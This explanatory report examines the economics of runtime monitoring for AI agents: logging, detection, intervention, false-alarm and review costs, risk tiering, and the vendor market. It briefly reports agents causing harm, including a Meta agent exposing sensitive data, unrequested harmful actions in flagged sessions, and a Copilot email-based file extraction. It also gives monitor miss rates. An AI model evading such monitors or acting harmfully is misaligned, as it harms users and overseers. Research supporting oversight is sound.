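# Will market incentives and policy requirements make runtime monitoring of AI agents standard?

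## What runtime monitoring is and who decides whether to use it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, it can use these tools to run code, update a customer database or send a payment. Definitions vary somewhat. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that no consensus definition exists and instead describes common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps towards a user's goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, a simpler definition that is easier to apply to data. Agents increasingly change things rather than just look them up. Srikumar and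 Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (2026) reports that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or execute financial transactions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

In runtime monitoring, an automated system observes an agent while it works and can flag a failure, halt the agent or call a person. Partnership on AI's September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, argued that agents need such monitoring but questioned whether market and policy incentives would support its adoption. The answer depends mostly on economics and law, because the company that would pay for a monitor is often not the only one harmed when an agent fails.

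### A monitored run at a bank

Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The agent verifies an applicant's identity, pulls a credit history and flags compliance risks. Suppose it can also open the account.

Each time the agent's underlying model picks an action, such as requesting a credit file, software between the agent and the tool adds the request to the trace. The trace records which model the agent called, which tools it used, what data it touched and what it did during one run. A monitor then compares the trace so far with a set of rules, such as that no account opens before the applicant passes the identity check. If the rules hold, the request goes through and the applicant notices nothing. If the agent has broken a rule, the system pauses the agent, undoes the step or hands the case to an employee.

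*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) presents this loop as a short algorithm. It includes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the trace does not yet show whether the agent has followed a rule. The monitor then advances a counter and continues. Every action goes into an append-only store where later tampering would be detectable, so the bank can reconstruct the run months afterwards.

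If the agent rejected the applicant, the employee who receives the case has to work out whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that this takes knowledge of lending and compliance as well as skill in sorting alerts.

### Logging, detection and intervention

A company can buy the first part of that loop without the rest. Many products labeled "observability" collect logs, traces and performance figures from agents. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) classes them as inherently retrospective, because engineers inspect the data after the run and the tools have no influence on it. Such a record helps with debugging and may help in a dispute, but it does not reverse a payment the agent has already made.

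Detection adds a judgment about whether something is wrong. Many failures don't show in the final output, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes, so the detector has to check the agent's steps as well as the result. For example, a bank's agent that never called the identity-checking tool can produce the same approval as one that did. The detector may be a set of fixed rules or a second AI model. Rules offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, while a supervising model has the same reliability problems as the agent it supervises, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

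Intervention requires the power to hold an action back. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a design for monitoring software, distinguishes between two kinds of event. An "observation event" reports what the agent is doing and lets it proceed. A "decision event" makes the operation wait until the monitors allow or block it, and if they block it, the tool never runs. Even a notice that arrives before the action is passive if someone has configured the software only to observe. Two banks could therefore have near-identical dashboards when only one of them could have stopped a transfer. This lack of control also occurs in practice. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey by a company that sells observability tools, 36% of respondents could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

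### Testing and permission limits

Companies have two other ways to make an agent safer, and both compete with monitoring for the same budget.

Testing before release shows what an agent does under controlled conditions. In use, agents work over long stretches with real users and changing systems, and Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* judges many existing evaluation methods ill-suited to that. Anthropic reached a similar view from its own usage data, much of which no pre-release test could have produced. In Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent proceed without approval for each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The same agent therefore runs under looser supervision a few months after release than on the first day, a change that a laboratory test would not detect.

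Limits on permissions need no detector and raise no false alarms (alerts about runs in which nothing was wrong). The bank can, for example, give its agent read-only access to credit files, or confine it to a sandbox, a sealed environment from which it cannot affect other systems. Some people conclude that companies should constrain agents by design instead of monitoring them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints work only for failures someone has predicted, and that monitoring exists for the others. That seems right, but the objection still has some economic merit, because an agent that cannot move money needs less watching. A company may sensibly spend on limits first and then want less monitoring. But limits cannot check how an agent uses the permissions it keeps. The onboarding agent, for example, must be able to reject people, so it may still reject the wrong ones.

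Human approval of every step would cover that case, but it would remove most of the speed that made the agent worth having. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale and recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its framework lists access controls, guardrails and human approvals as "controls", with logging and monitoring as a separate component. Runtime monitoring, as the term is used here, falls into both categories, since a guardrail that checks an action and blocks it is both monitoring and controlling the agent.

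### Who sees the run and who can stop it

The *model developer* trains the underlying AI model but may see only part of what an agent does. When other companies build agents on Claude, Anthropic sees individual tool calls but has no reliable way to join them into whole sessions. It cannot tell whether a trade the model ordered went through or whether a person later reviewed it. It can follow entire runs in Claude Code, its own product. A developer can act on what it sees, for instance by running automated classifiers over the model's outputs to catch breaches of its own policies, but it has no obvious way to know that a particular bank requires an identity check before opening an account.

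The *agent provider* builds the agent on a model and sells or supplies it. IMDA now separates companies that offer a platform for agents from those that build a finished system or app on one. These firms shape what an agent records and whether outside software can pause its actions, so they can make monitoring easy or nearly impossible for everyone after them in the supply chain. In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the frameworks now in use do not consistently generate the records enterprises need for monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes work to fix this with a common format in which different frameworks would report comparable traces and logs.

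The *deployer*, here the bank, uses the agent in its own business. It can see whether the account really opened, it holds the client's file, and it can cut off the agent's access to its systems. It is therefore the best placed to intervene, and it usually decides whether to buy a monitor. But it depends on others for information, because the data about a run is spread across several companies that, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, do not share it. Responsibility within an organisation can also be unclear. In the Splunk survey covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, 38% of respondents worked in organisations with no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that what gets monitored depends more on the engineering budget than on the risk.

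The last party is the *affected outsider*, such as a rejected applicant or someone whose stolen identity the agent used to open an account. Outsiders see the outcome but not the trace. They can complain or sue after the harm is done, but they cannot stop a run, and they have little information about the agent beforehand. A Cambridge-led team examined 30 leading agents and found formal safety and evaluation documents for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

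This arrangement might produce too little monitoring. One reason is *external harm*, an economic term for loss that an agent causes to people or companies other than the one running it. The victim of the stolen identity bears such a loss, and a bank that counts only its own costs will ignore it when setting the monitoring budget.

*Free riding* means benefiting from others' spending on safety without paying a share. A provider that skips monitoring still benefits from any public trust in agents that its more careful competitors have earned.

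### The Partnership on AI report

Partnership on AI is an American nonprofit that brings technology companies together with universities and civil society groups. It discloses that its early funding came from multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. It released the failure-detection report on 11 September 2025 as the first publication of a larger project on agent monitoring. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* credits Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with seed funding for that project.

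Thirteen people wrote it. Three work at the Partnership, led by Madhulika Srikumar, who also co-wrote the article with the bank example. Others came from OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Richmond's law school, and from policy and research bodies including the Alan Turing Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. So people at companies that sell agents agreed that agents need real-time controls. Their agreement gives the claim some weight, but it doesn't commit their employers to build or buy anything.

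The report does not ask for equal monitoring of every agent. Three factors determine how robust detection should be:

- *Stakes*, or how serious a failure could be. An agent with access to sensitive personal and financial data ranks high; one that summarises content ranks low.
- *Reversibility*, or how easily someone can undo the action. A financial transaction counts as irreversible, while work in a test environment can be rolled back.
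- *Affordances*, or what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that selects and chains tools as it goes has wide affordances, and one with a fixed workflow has narrow ones.

The bank's agent scores high on the first factor, and also on the second once it sends messages or moves money. Its designers control the third. Because no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends layers of control that operate before an action, during it and across the sequence of steps.

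These categories are illustrative and have no thresholds, so two careful companies could apply them and disagree. They do suggest that the need for heavy monitoring is concentrated. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of nearly a million calls, almost half of them in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and reverse. The irreversible share may well grow as agents move into finance and medicine, and a single bad call can do a lot of damage.

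There are practical reasons to doubt the incentives for monitoring. Partnership on AI warned that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm operators with alerts or miss critical failures.

### What would count as standard

Three measures together make a better test of whether runtime monitoring is standard than asking whether most companies say they use it.

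The first is the share of agents covered. This share depends on what is counted, because a company may monitor its one customer-facing agent and ignore forty internal ones. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which concerns after-the-fact review at AI developers, recommends that companies report the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. The same breakdown would suit deployers. If nearly all agents that do high-stakes work or take irreversible actions had monitors, it would be fair to call monitoring standard even if note-taking agents had none.

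The second measure is how well a monitor detects failures, which varies widely. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) simulated a simple monitor that watches for signs such as an agent repeating the same steps. It caught 95.5% of failures on a coding agent's runs. On a retail customer-service benchmark it caught 60%, and only 31% of its alarms were correct, which by the paper's figures was slightly worse than flagging the same number of runs at random. A version tuned to raise no false alarms on the coding runs caught just 11.3% of failures. A deployer could truthfully say that it monitors its agents in any of these cases.

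Better detectors exist. The one in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm budget of 5%, and took microseconds per step. Suppose the bank handled 1,000 applications a day, 20 of them went wrong, and the detector did as well there as in the tests. It would catch about 14 failures and miss six. If the budget means 5% of sound runs, it would also raise 49 false alarms, and staff would have to check all 63 alarms to find the 14 real failures.

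The third measure is the power to intervene, which means whether the monitor can hold an action and whether somebody with authority responds in time. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. A complete log of those two hours would have satisfied the first measure without protecting the people whose data was exposed.

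## When monitoring pays for the company that runs the agent

A deployer that looks only at its own accounts can treat the choice of a monitor as a calculation. Monitoring pays when

*failures per year × share caught in time × the company's own loss per failure*

comes to more than the yearly cost of logging, extra computation and reviewing alerts. "In time" means before the loss happens. The company's own loss covers refunds, repairs, departing customers and any damages it really expects to pay, but not losses that fall on anyone else.

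### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000,000 times a year at $0.50 a run, or $500,000 a year. Twenty of those runs go badly wrong, and each costs the company $20,000. A monitor that catches 60% of them prevents 12 failures and avoids $240,000 in losses. Logging costs $40,000, the monitor's computation adds $5,000 (1% of the cost of running the agent), and each alert costs $15 in staff time.

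If the monitor raises a false alarm on 0.5% of runs, staff review 5,000 false alarms at a cost of $75,000. Monitoring then costs $120,000 in total, and the company comes out $120,000 ahead. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, review costs $300,000, the total rises to $345,000, and the company loses $105,000, even though the monitor catches the same failures. The company breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

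| Case | Saved | Logging | Computation | Review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% false alarms | $240,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $75,000 | $120,000 |
| 2% false alarms | $240,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $300,000 | −$105,000 |
| 0.5% false alarms, 23.7% extra computation | $240,000 | $40,000 | $118,500 | $75,000 | $6,500 |
| 0.5% false alarms, $75 per review | $240,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $375,000 | −$180,000 |

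In this example, whether monitoring pays depends more on the cost of review than on the cost of computation. A monitor that raises the computing bill by almost a quarter still roughly breaks even, but a modest rise in false alarms or review time eliminates the gain. These inputs are all made up, so they need checking against measurements.

### Extra computation

The best-documented fall in cost comes from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, AI models that check conversations with Claude for attempts to extract dangerous information, chiefly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built them to stop people from misusing Claude, not to notice when an agent skips an identity check, so they are only a rough guide to what monitoring agents costs in general.

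The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the new version adds about 1%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain how they reduced the cost. They first tried a classifier that reads both sides of a conversation, which was harder to fool but cost about 50% more than the original. They then added a smaller classifier, at about a third of the cost of the large one, to screen every conversation and pass on only the suspicious ones, roughly 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 per conversation, the pair costs 1/3 + (10% × 1), or about 0.43. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on every conversation.

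So the next saving had to come from the cheap check. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. The share of traffic refused also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the general technique of running a cheap check first to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation threw out most of the candidates.

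Most deployers can't copy this, because a probe needs access to the model's internal state. A bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have that access, so it can only use fixed rules or a second AI model as the judge.

Checking an agent against rules takes very little time. In tests reported in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, connecting a simple workflow to its first monitor added about 1.1 milliseconds, and writing an audit record took under a tenth of a millisecond. Those monitors did no real checking, so working ones would take at least that long. *VIGIL* (2026), which turns an agent's written instructions into rules and checks its behaviour against them, took 4.38 seconds in total, of which the check took 0.27 seconds. Nearly all the rest was a single model call to write the rules, which a deployer could store and reuse.

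Using an AI judge to check every action would cost the company in the example more than it could save. *The Agent Knew* (2026) found that one such judge used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn, and 41 to 64 times as much for agents whose design activates only part of the model at once. Each judgment took about 33 seconds. Even at 4 times, the judge would cost the company $2 million a year and prevent at most $400,000 in losses. The agents in that test were fairly small open models. The ratio would be lower for an expensive agent, but probably not low enough for the judge to pay for itself. If a cheap filter sent only 1% of the work to the same judge, the judge would cost $20,000 a year, plus the cost of the filter.

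### Logging

The example's logging bill is 8% of the cost of running the agent, but real bills can be much higher. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use in client onboarding would be impractically expensive for a bank.

Splunk, a monitoring-software company that Cisco owns, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries for its 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, observability cost more than the infrastructure it covered in 57% of the respondents' organisations, and half had received a surprise bill that year for telemetry (the logs, traces and measurements that software sends out). These figures cover whole IT systems, not just agents.

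In a survey by the research firm Omdia, 59% of more than 300 IT decision-makers had ended or delayed an agent deployment because observability cost too much (Apica, 2026). These projects included agents for compliance and fraud detection. For 69%, observability on agent projects cost more than computing and infrastructure combined, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey Surfaces Massive Spike in Telemetry Data Being Generated in AI Era*. Apica commissioned the survey and sells tools for managing telemetry, so it has an interest in alarming numbers. But if logging in the example did cost more than running the agent, it would exceed $500,000, and even a perfect detector couldn't justify it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, monitoring stops paying for itself once logging costs $160,000.

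Many companies already keep traces for debugging or to satisfy an auditor, so only the additional cost of monitoring belongs in the calculation. They can also reduce that cost by logging less. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network engineers, who learned to record perhaps one data packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for spotting trends but not for reliably stopping individual failures, since a one-in-1,000 sample of the example's runs would include a serious failure about once every 50 years.

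### Reviewing alerts

The $15 in the example pays for 15 minutes from someone who costs $60 an hour. It is hard to say whether that is realistic. Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch company networks for intruders, and the findings conflict.

Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* puts the average investigation at about 75 minutes, which at $60 an hour costs $75 per alert, the last row of the table. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a study in which the average organisation gets 4,330 alerts a day, has seven people to deal with them and investigates 37%. Each person therefore investigates almost 230 alerts a day, spending about two minutes on each. Both studies came from companies that sell AI tools for handling alerts, and "investigate" can't mean the same thing in both. A deployer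 would do better to time its own reviewers. In the example, with 0.5% false alarms, monitoring stops paying for itself when reviewing an alert costs $39.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. The better of the two monitors produces 12 real alerts and 5,000 false ones, so a reviewer reads more than 400 alerts for each real failure. Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this obstacle, known as the base-rate fallacy.

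People who read hundreds of false alarms stop paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so employees might do better. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. If reviewers in the example dismissed half of the real alerts, the monitor would save $120,000, which is what it costs.

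Sorting alerts helps when staff can't read them all. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, combined five simple signals, such as how rare a type of alert is and how many different alerts hit the same machine. Across eight sets of network-security alerts, sorting by the combined signals scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity label. The score is the chance that a random real alert ranks above a random false one, so a random order would score 0.5. Nobody has shown that the same signals work for agents, but staff who monitor agents also have limited time to read alerts.

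A company can also handle most alerts without involving a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they happen. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to a retry, which probably costs a few cents instead of $15. This design could improve the economics of monitoring more than any further fall in computing costs, at least where a retry is harmless. It wouldn't help much with a rejected loan application, because a person still has to decide what was fair.

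### Where to set the alarm

Most monitors produce a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before an alarm sounds. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) expresses the choice as picking the threshold *t* that maximises

*b* × R₁(*t*) − *c* × R₀(*t*) − C(*t*)

Here R₁ is the share of real failures the monitor catches, R₀ is the false-alarm rate, *b* is the value of the catches, *c* is the cost of the false alarms, and C is the cost of the monitor.

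Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real sessions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. If the same rates applied to the runs in the example and a person reviewed each alarm, the second check would avoid 81,000 false alarms and save about $1.2 million in review. It would also let through two more failures, costing the company $42,000. A company would accept that trade unless each failure cost it more than about $580,000, however much harm the two failures did to other people.

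Anthropic's rates are per action, and a run may contain many actions. If a run has ten checked actions and errors are independent, a 0.4% false-alarm rate per action would produce a false alarm in about 4% of runs, three times the example's break-even rate. The 17% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Claude Code's auto mode does worse on harder tests. Researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich gave Claude Code ambiguous requests, such as loosely worded instructions to clean up branches or cancel jobs. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Ordinary work is less ambiguous on average, but a deployer whose employees give vague instructions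 shouldn't use the vendor's figures in its business case.

### Gains beyond avoided losses

The only benefit counted so far is the 12 prevented failures. Companies may get other benefits from monitoring, and some of these come every day, which makes monitoring easier to justify to a finance department.

Monitoring can reduce the cost of running the agent, because failing agents tend to keep going. In the tests behind *CURA* (2026), an alarm system for agents that operate a computer, the average failed task cost $0.312, 3.7 times the $0.085 for the average solved one. If 10% of the example's runs got stuck this way but did no other harm, they would take up about $146,000 of the $500,000 budget. A monitor that halved this waste would save $73,000, nearly enough to pay for reviewing 5,000 false alarms. *MCAIR* (2026), which monitors agents and corrects them as they run, cut the use of tokens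 (the units of text that providers charge for) by 33% with one model and 21% with another. That test focused on failures, so the saving on a normal mix of work would be smaller.

The same records help with debugging. *VIGIL* found an NVIDIA workflow with no limit on retries, so an agent could resubmit jobs to expensive processors indefinitely. The records can also show where money goes. IT-Online reports that 91% of the "leaders" in Splunk's survey could accurately trace their AI costs to particular agents and models, compared with 69% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because close monitoring of cost and usage is one of the practices that distinguish the leaders in the first place.

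The largest gain from monitoring may be that agents can work with less human supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper also describes two systems with almost identical accuracy. To reach a reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over a million runs, the difference is 96,000 reviews, which would cost $1.44 million at $15 each. That is six times what the example's monitor saves by preventing failures. The reliability target was only 76%, and the work was harder than most companies would give an agent, so this figure only indicates the possible scale of the savings.

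Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes, although keen users may already have been more productive.

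In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on most plans for the classifier's extra tokens and made auto mode their default. No law required Anthropic to cover this cost, and it seems to have done so largely because the monitor makes the product faster to use. That is encouraging for adoption, but the speed gain depends on people having approved each step before, so a company whose agents already run unsupervised would not get it.

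More autonomy also gives an agent more chances to do damage, which could cancel part of the safety gain. But among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't asked for was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This comparison is inconclusive because an AI model graded the harm and users may choose different modes for different work.

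### How much to spend: the Gordon-Loeb model

The worked example covers the decision whether to buy one particular monitor. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of a related decision, how much a company should spend on information security in total. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes their original model.

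A threat arrives with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *v* if the company does nothing more, and then costs ℓ. The expected loss is *vp*ℓ. Spending an amount *z* lowers the chance of success from *v* to S(*z*, *v*). Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always helps, that each dollar helps less than the one before, and that enough money brings the chance close to zero. The company cares only about averages, and it chooses *z* to maximise

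(*v* − S(*z*, *v*)) × *p*ℓ − *z*

The company therefore keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For the two families of S that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget is at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

The 1/*e* figure is easy to derive for one of the two families. If the expected loss is L and spending *z* shrinks it to L*e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the money is, then the best budget is *z* = ln(*k*L)/*k*. As a share of the loss, that is ln(*k*L)/(*k*L), which peaks at 1/*e* when *k*L equals *e*. *k*L is what the first dollar saves. If it is below $1, the company should spend nothing. If it is very large, protection works so well that spending a small share of the loss is enough.

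In the example the expected loss is $400,000, so the ceiling is about $147,000. The monitor with 0.5% false alarms costs less than that, and the one with 2% costs far more. A monitor that costs more than the ceiling can still be better than none. One that cost $200,000 and saved $240,000 would leave the company $40,000 better off, but under Gordon and Loeb's assumptions a cheaper arrangement would have left it with a larger net gain.

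The model fits agents imperfectly because companies buy whole monitors rather than adding protection a dollar at a time, and because prices change quickly. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) drops the assumption of smooth returns and considers spending over several periods. It finds that an expected change in technology can lower the best level of spending. A deployer that saw classifier overhead fall from 23.7% to 1% might reasonably wait for the next improvement, but its agents would run unmonitored in the meantime.

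Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as fixed, but a thief who wants an agent to send money will look for the company with the weakest defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and the defender's best budget can then rise as high as the entire potential loss. The 37% ceiling is therefore more believable for an agent's accidental errors than for attacks on the agent.

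*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) shows that the best investment in the model can be zero when vulnerability is very low, and also when it is very high, because each dollar then achieves too little. This suggests that a company should fix a hopelessly unreliable agent or take it out of use rather than monitor it. An extension that accounts for harm to outsiders, summarised in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), raises the socially best budget by at most 37% of the expected external loss.

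### Monitoring the risky runs first

Like Partnership on AI, Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to tier their monitoring by risk. The formula supports them strongly.

Suppose 50,000 of the example's million runs can move money, and these account for 16 of the 20 failures. If the company uses the bad monitor, with its 2% false-alarm rate, on those runs alone, it saves 16 × 60% × $20,000 = $192,000. Logging and computation costs fall proportionally to $2,250, and reviewing 1,000 false alarms costs $15,000. The net gain is about $175,000, which is more than the good monitor's net gain across all runs. Extending monitoring to the other 950,000 runs would cost $114,000 and save $48,000, even with the good monitor.

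Claude Code sets the level of monitoring for each action instead of for each agent. The agent can read files without a check and edit files inside the project folder, since the user can undo those edits. The classifier examines only the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. This seems better than sorting whole agents into classes, since a mostly harmless agent may occasionally do something drastic. Customers also add their own, stricter checks for the riskiest work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he still checks each step by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure.

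Tiered monitoring fails when a company misjudges the risk. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's sensitive files by sending an email, even though office assistants seem to need only light monitoring. Budget pressure can also lead companies to set crude tiers. In a survey by Elastic, which sells observability software, 42% of respondents were saving money by deploying observability only in critical environments. Elastic warns that this can leave gaps.

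The most likely mistake is to undervalue rare, large losses. Suppose the company in the example also faces a 2% chance each year of a $10 million failure, which adds $200,000 to its expected annual loss. Nine out of ten such companies would go five years without this kind of failure, so a budget based on their incident records would leave it out. If the monitor also caught 60% of these failures, it would save another $120,000 a year on average, and the version with 2% false alarms would go from losing $105,000 to gaining $15,000. A company that the loss would bankrupt has reason to pay more for monitoring than it would save on average.

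It is hard to know whether the monitor would catch 60% of them, because nobody has enough examples to test it on. Budgets also don't usually follow estimates of this kind. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of security teams, found that 74% of security leaders used intelligence about current threats in daily operations but only 26% used it to set spending. Crowley writes that most organisations base their annual security budgets on vendors' proposals, past spending and executives' instinct.

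## The market for monitoring tools and how many companies use them

Even when a monitor would in theory be worth its cost, a company deploying AI agents may not buy one because it can't find a good one or can't tell which ones are good. Companies can now find a supplier easily, but still have much more trouble judging the product. Estimates of how many companies monitor their agents range from 8% to about 70%, depending on the question asked.

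### Who sells monitoring

Some suppliers are start-ups that specialise in agents, such as Zenity, which sells logging, detection and intervention together. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its product. The software maps the agents in a company's network and records which tools and data each one can reach. An administrator describes forbidden behaviour in ordinary language, and an AI assistant turns the description into rules. The software checks every agent action against these rules. If an action breaks one, the software blocks the action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is.

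Established observability companies, such as Dynatrace, New Relic and Splunk, already collect logs from their customers' software, so they can add agent monitoring to existing contracts. But about half the respondents to Splunk's 2026 survey said their observability tools weren't built to monitor AI, according to Help Net Security.

Security companies already have software that can cut a machine or a user off from a network, and they are extending it to agents. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, remove its network access and prevent it from restarting (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). The switch is manual, so it only helps once somebody has noticed the problem.

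The remaining suppliers also sell the agents or the platform the agents run on. Microsoft offers Agent 365, a product for governing and observing agents, alongside its office software and its own agents. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage agents. Its early adopters included HP, Oracle, State Farm and Uber, according to TechInformed. Anthropic builds a monitor into Claude Code, as described above.

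### Acquisitions in 2025 and 2026

The established companies are buying the specialists. The table lists the deals that matter most for monitoring.

| Announced | Buyer | Target | Price | What the target sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Chronosphere | $3.35 billion | Observability |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Undisclosed | Security tests for AI systems |
| August 2026 | Dynatrace | Arize | $915 million | Traces and evaluation of agents |
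| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million (reported) | Filters for agents in use; simulated attacks |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Rules and blocking for agents |

Palo Alto Networks has made the most acquisitions. ITPro's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Applied Compute in hybrid AI push* also lists Protect AI, which the company agreed to buy in April 2025, and three smaller purchases in 2026: Koi, which secures agents on employees' devices, the AI gateway Portkey, and the agent platform Console. Data companies have also made acquisitions. Snowflake completed its purchase of the observability firm Observe in February 2026, and Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August to add security and compliance tools, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

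The last three deals in the table total $2.1 billion in less than four months. The buyers are paying mostly for sales they hope to make later. F5 expects Zenity to contribute $20 million to revenue in the current fiscal year, although F5 will own the company for only part of that year, and it cut its profit forecast by 4.1% to pay for combining the products. Dynatrace cites a projection that the AI observability market will exceed $10 billion by 2030 (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). These prices are good evidence that well-informed companies expect demand for monitoring, but weak evidence of how many deployers have a monitor switched on today.

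The deals probably still help adoption. When a security company adds agent monitoring to software that thousands of customers already run, they can turn on a feature instead of choosing a new supplier, negotiating a contract and connecting another product.

### Build, buy or bundle

A deployer can also build its own monitor, often from free software components. Arize publishes an open-source tool called Phoenix, which Dynatrace has promised to keep supporting after the acquisition. This approach suits a company with unusual rules or with traces too sensitive to send to a supplier. The difficulty is the fixed cost of building. In the worked example above, the good monitor left the company $120,000 a year better off before it paid for the software. That would barely cover one experienced engineer in the United States. A company with ten times as many runs could pay for a small team.

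A specialist supplier spreads the engineering over many customers, but the deployer still has to define what counts as a failure.

The third choice is to take whatever comes with software the company already uses. Bundled pricing can strongly favor this choice. SAMexpert lists the monthly per-user prices of four Microsoft products: the E5 office and security suite at $60, the Copilot assistant at $30, the Entra identity suite at $12 and Agent 365 at $15. Bought separately, they cost $117 in total, but Microsoft also sells all four as a package called E7 for $99.

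A customer that wants the first three pays $102 for them. The package costs $3 less and includes Agent 365, so this customer saves money by taking the monitoring too. Licensing Agent 365 alone for 1,000 employees would cost $180,000 a year, which is more than the company in the example could gain from a good monitor. A customer with only the office suite would pay another $39 per user for the package, mostly for things other than monitoring.

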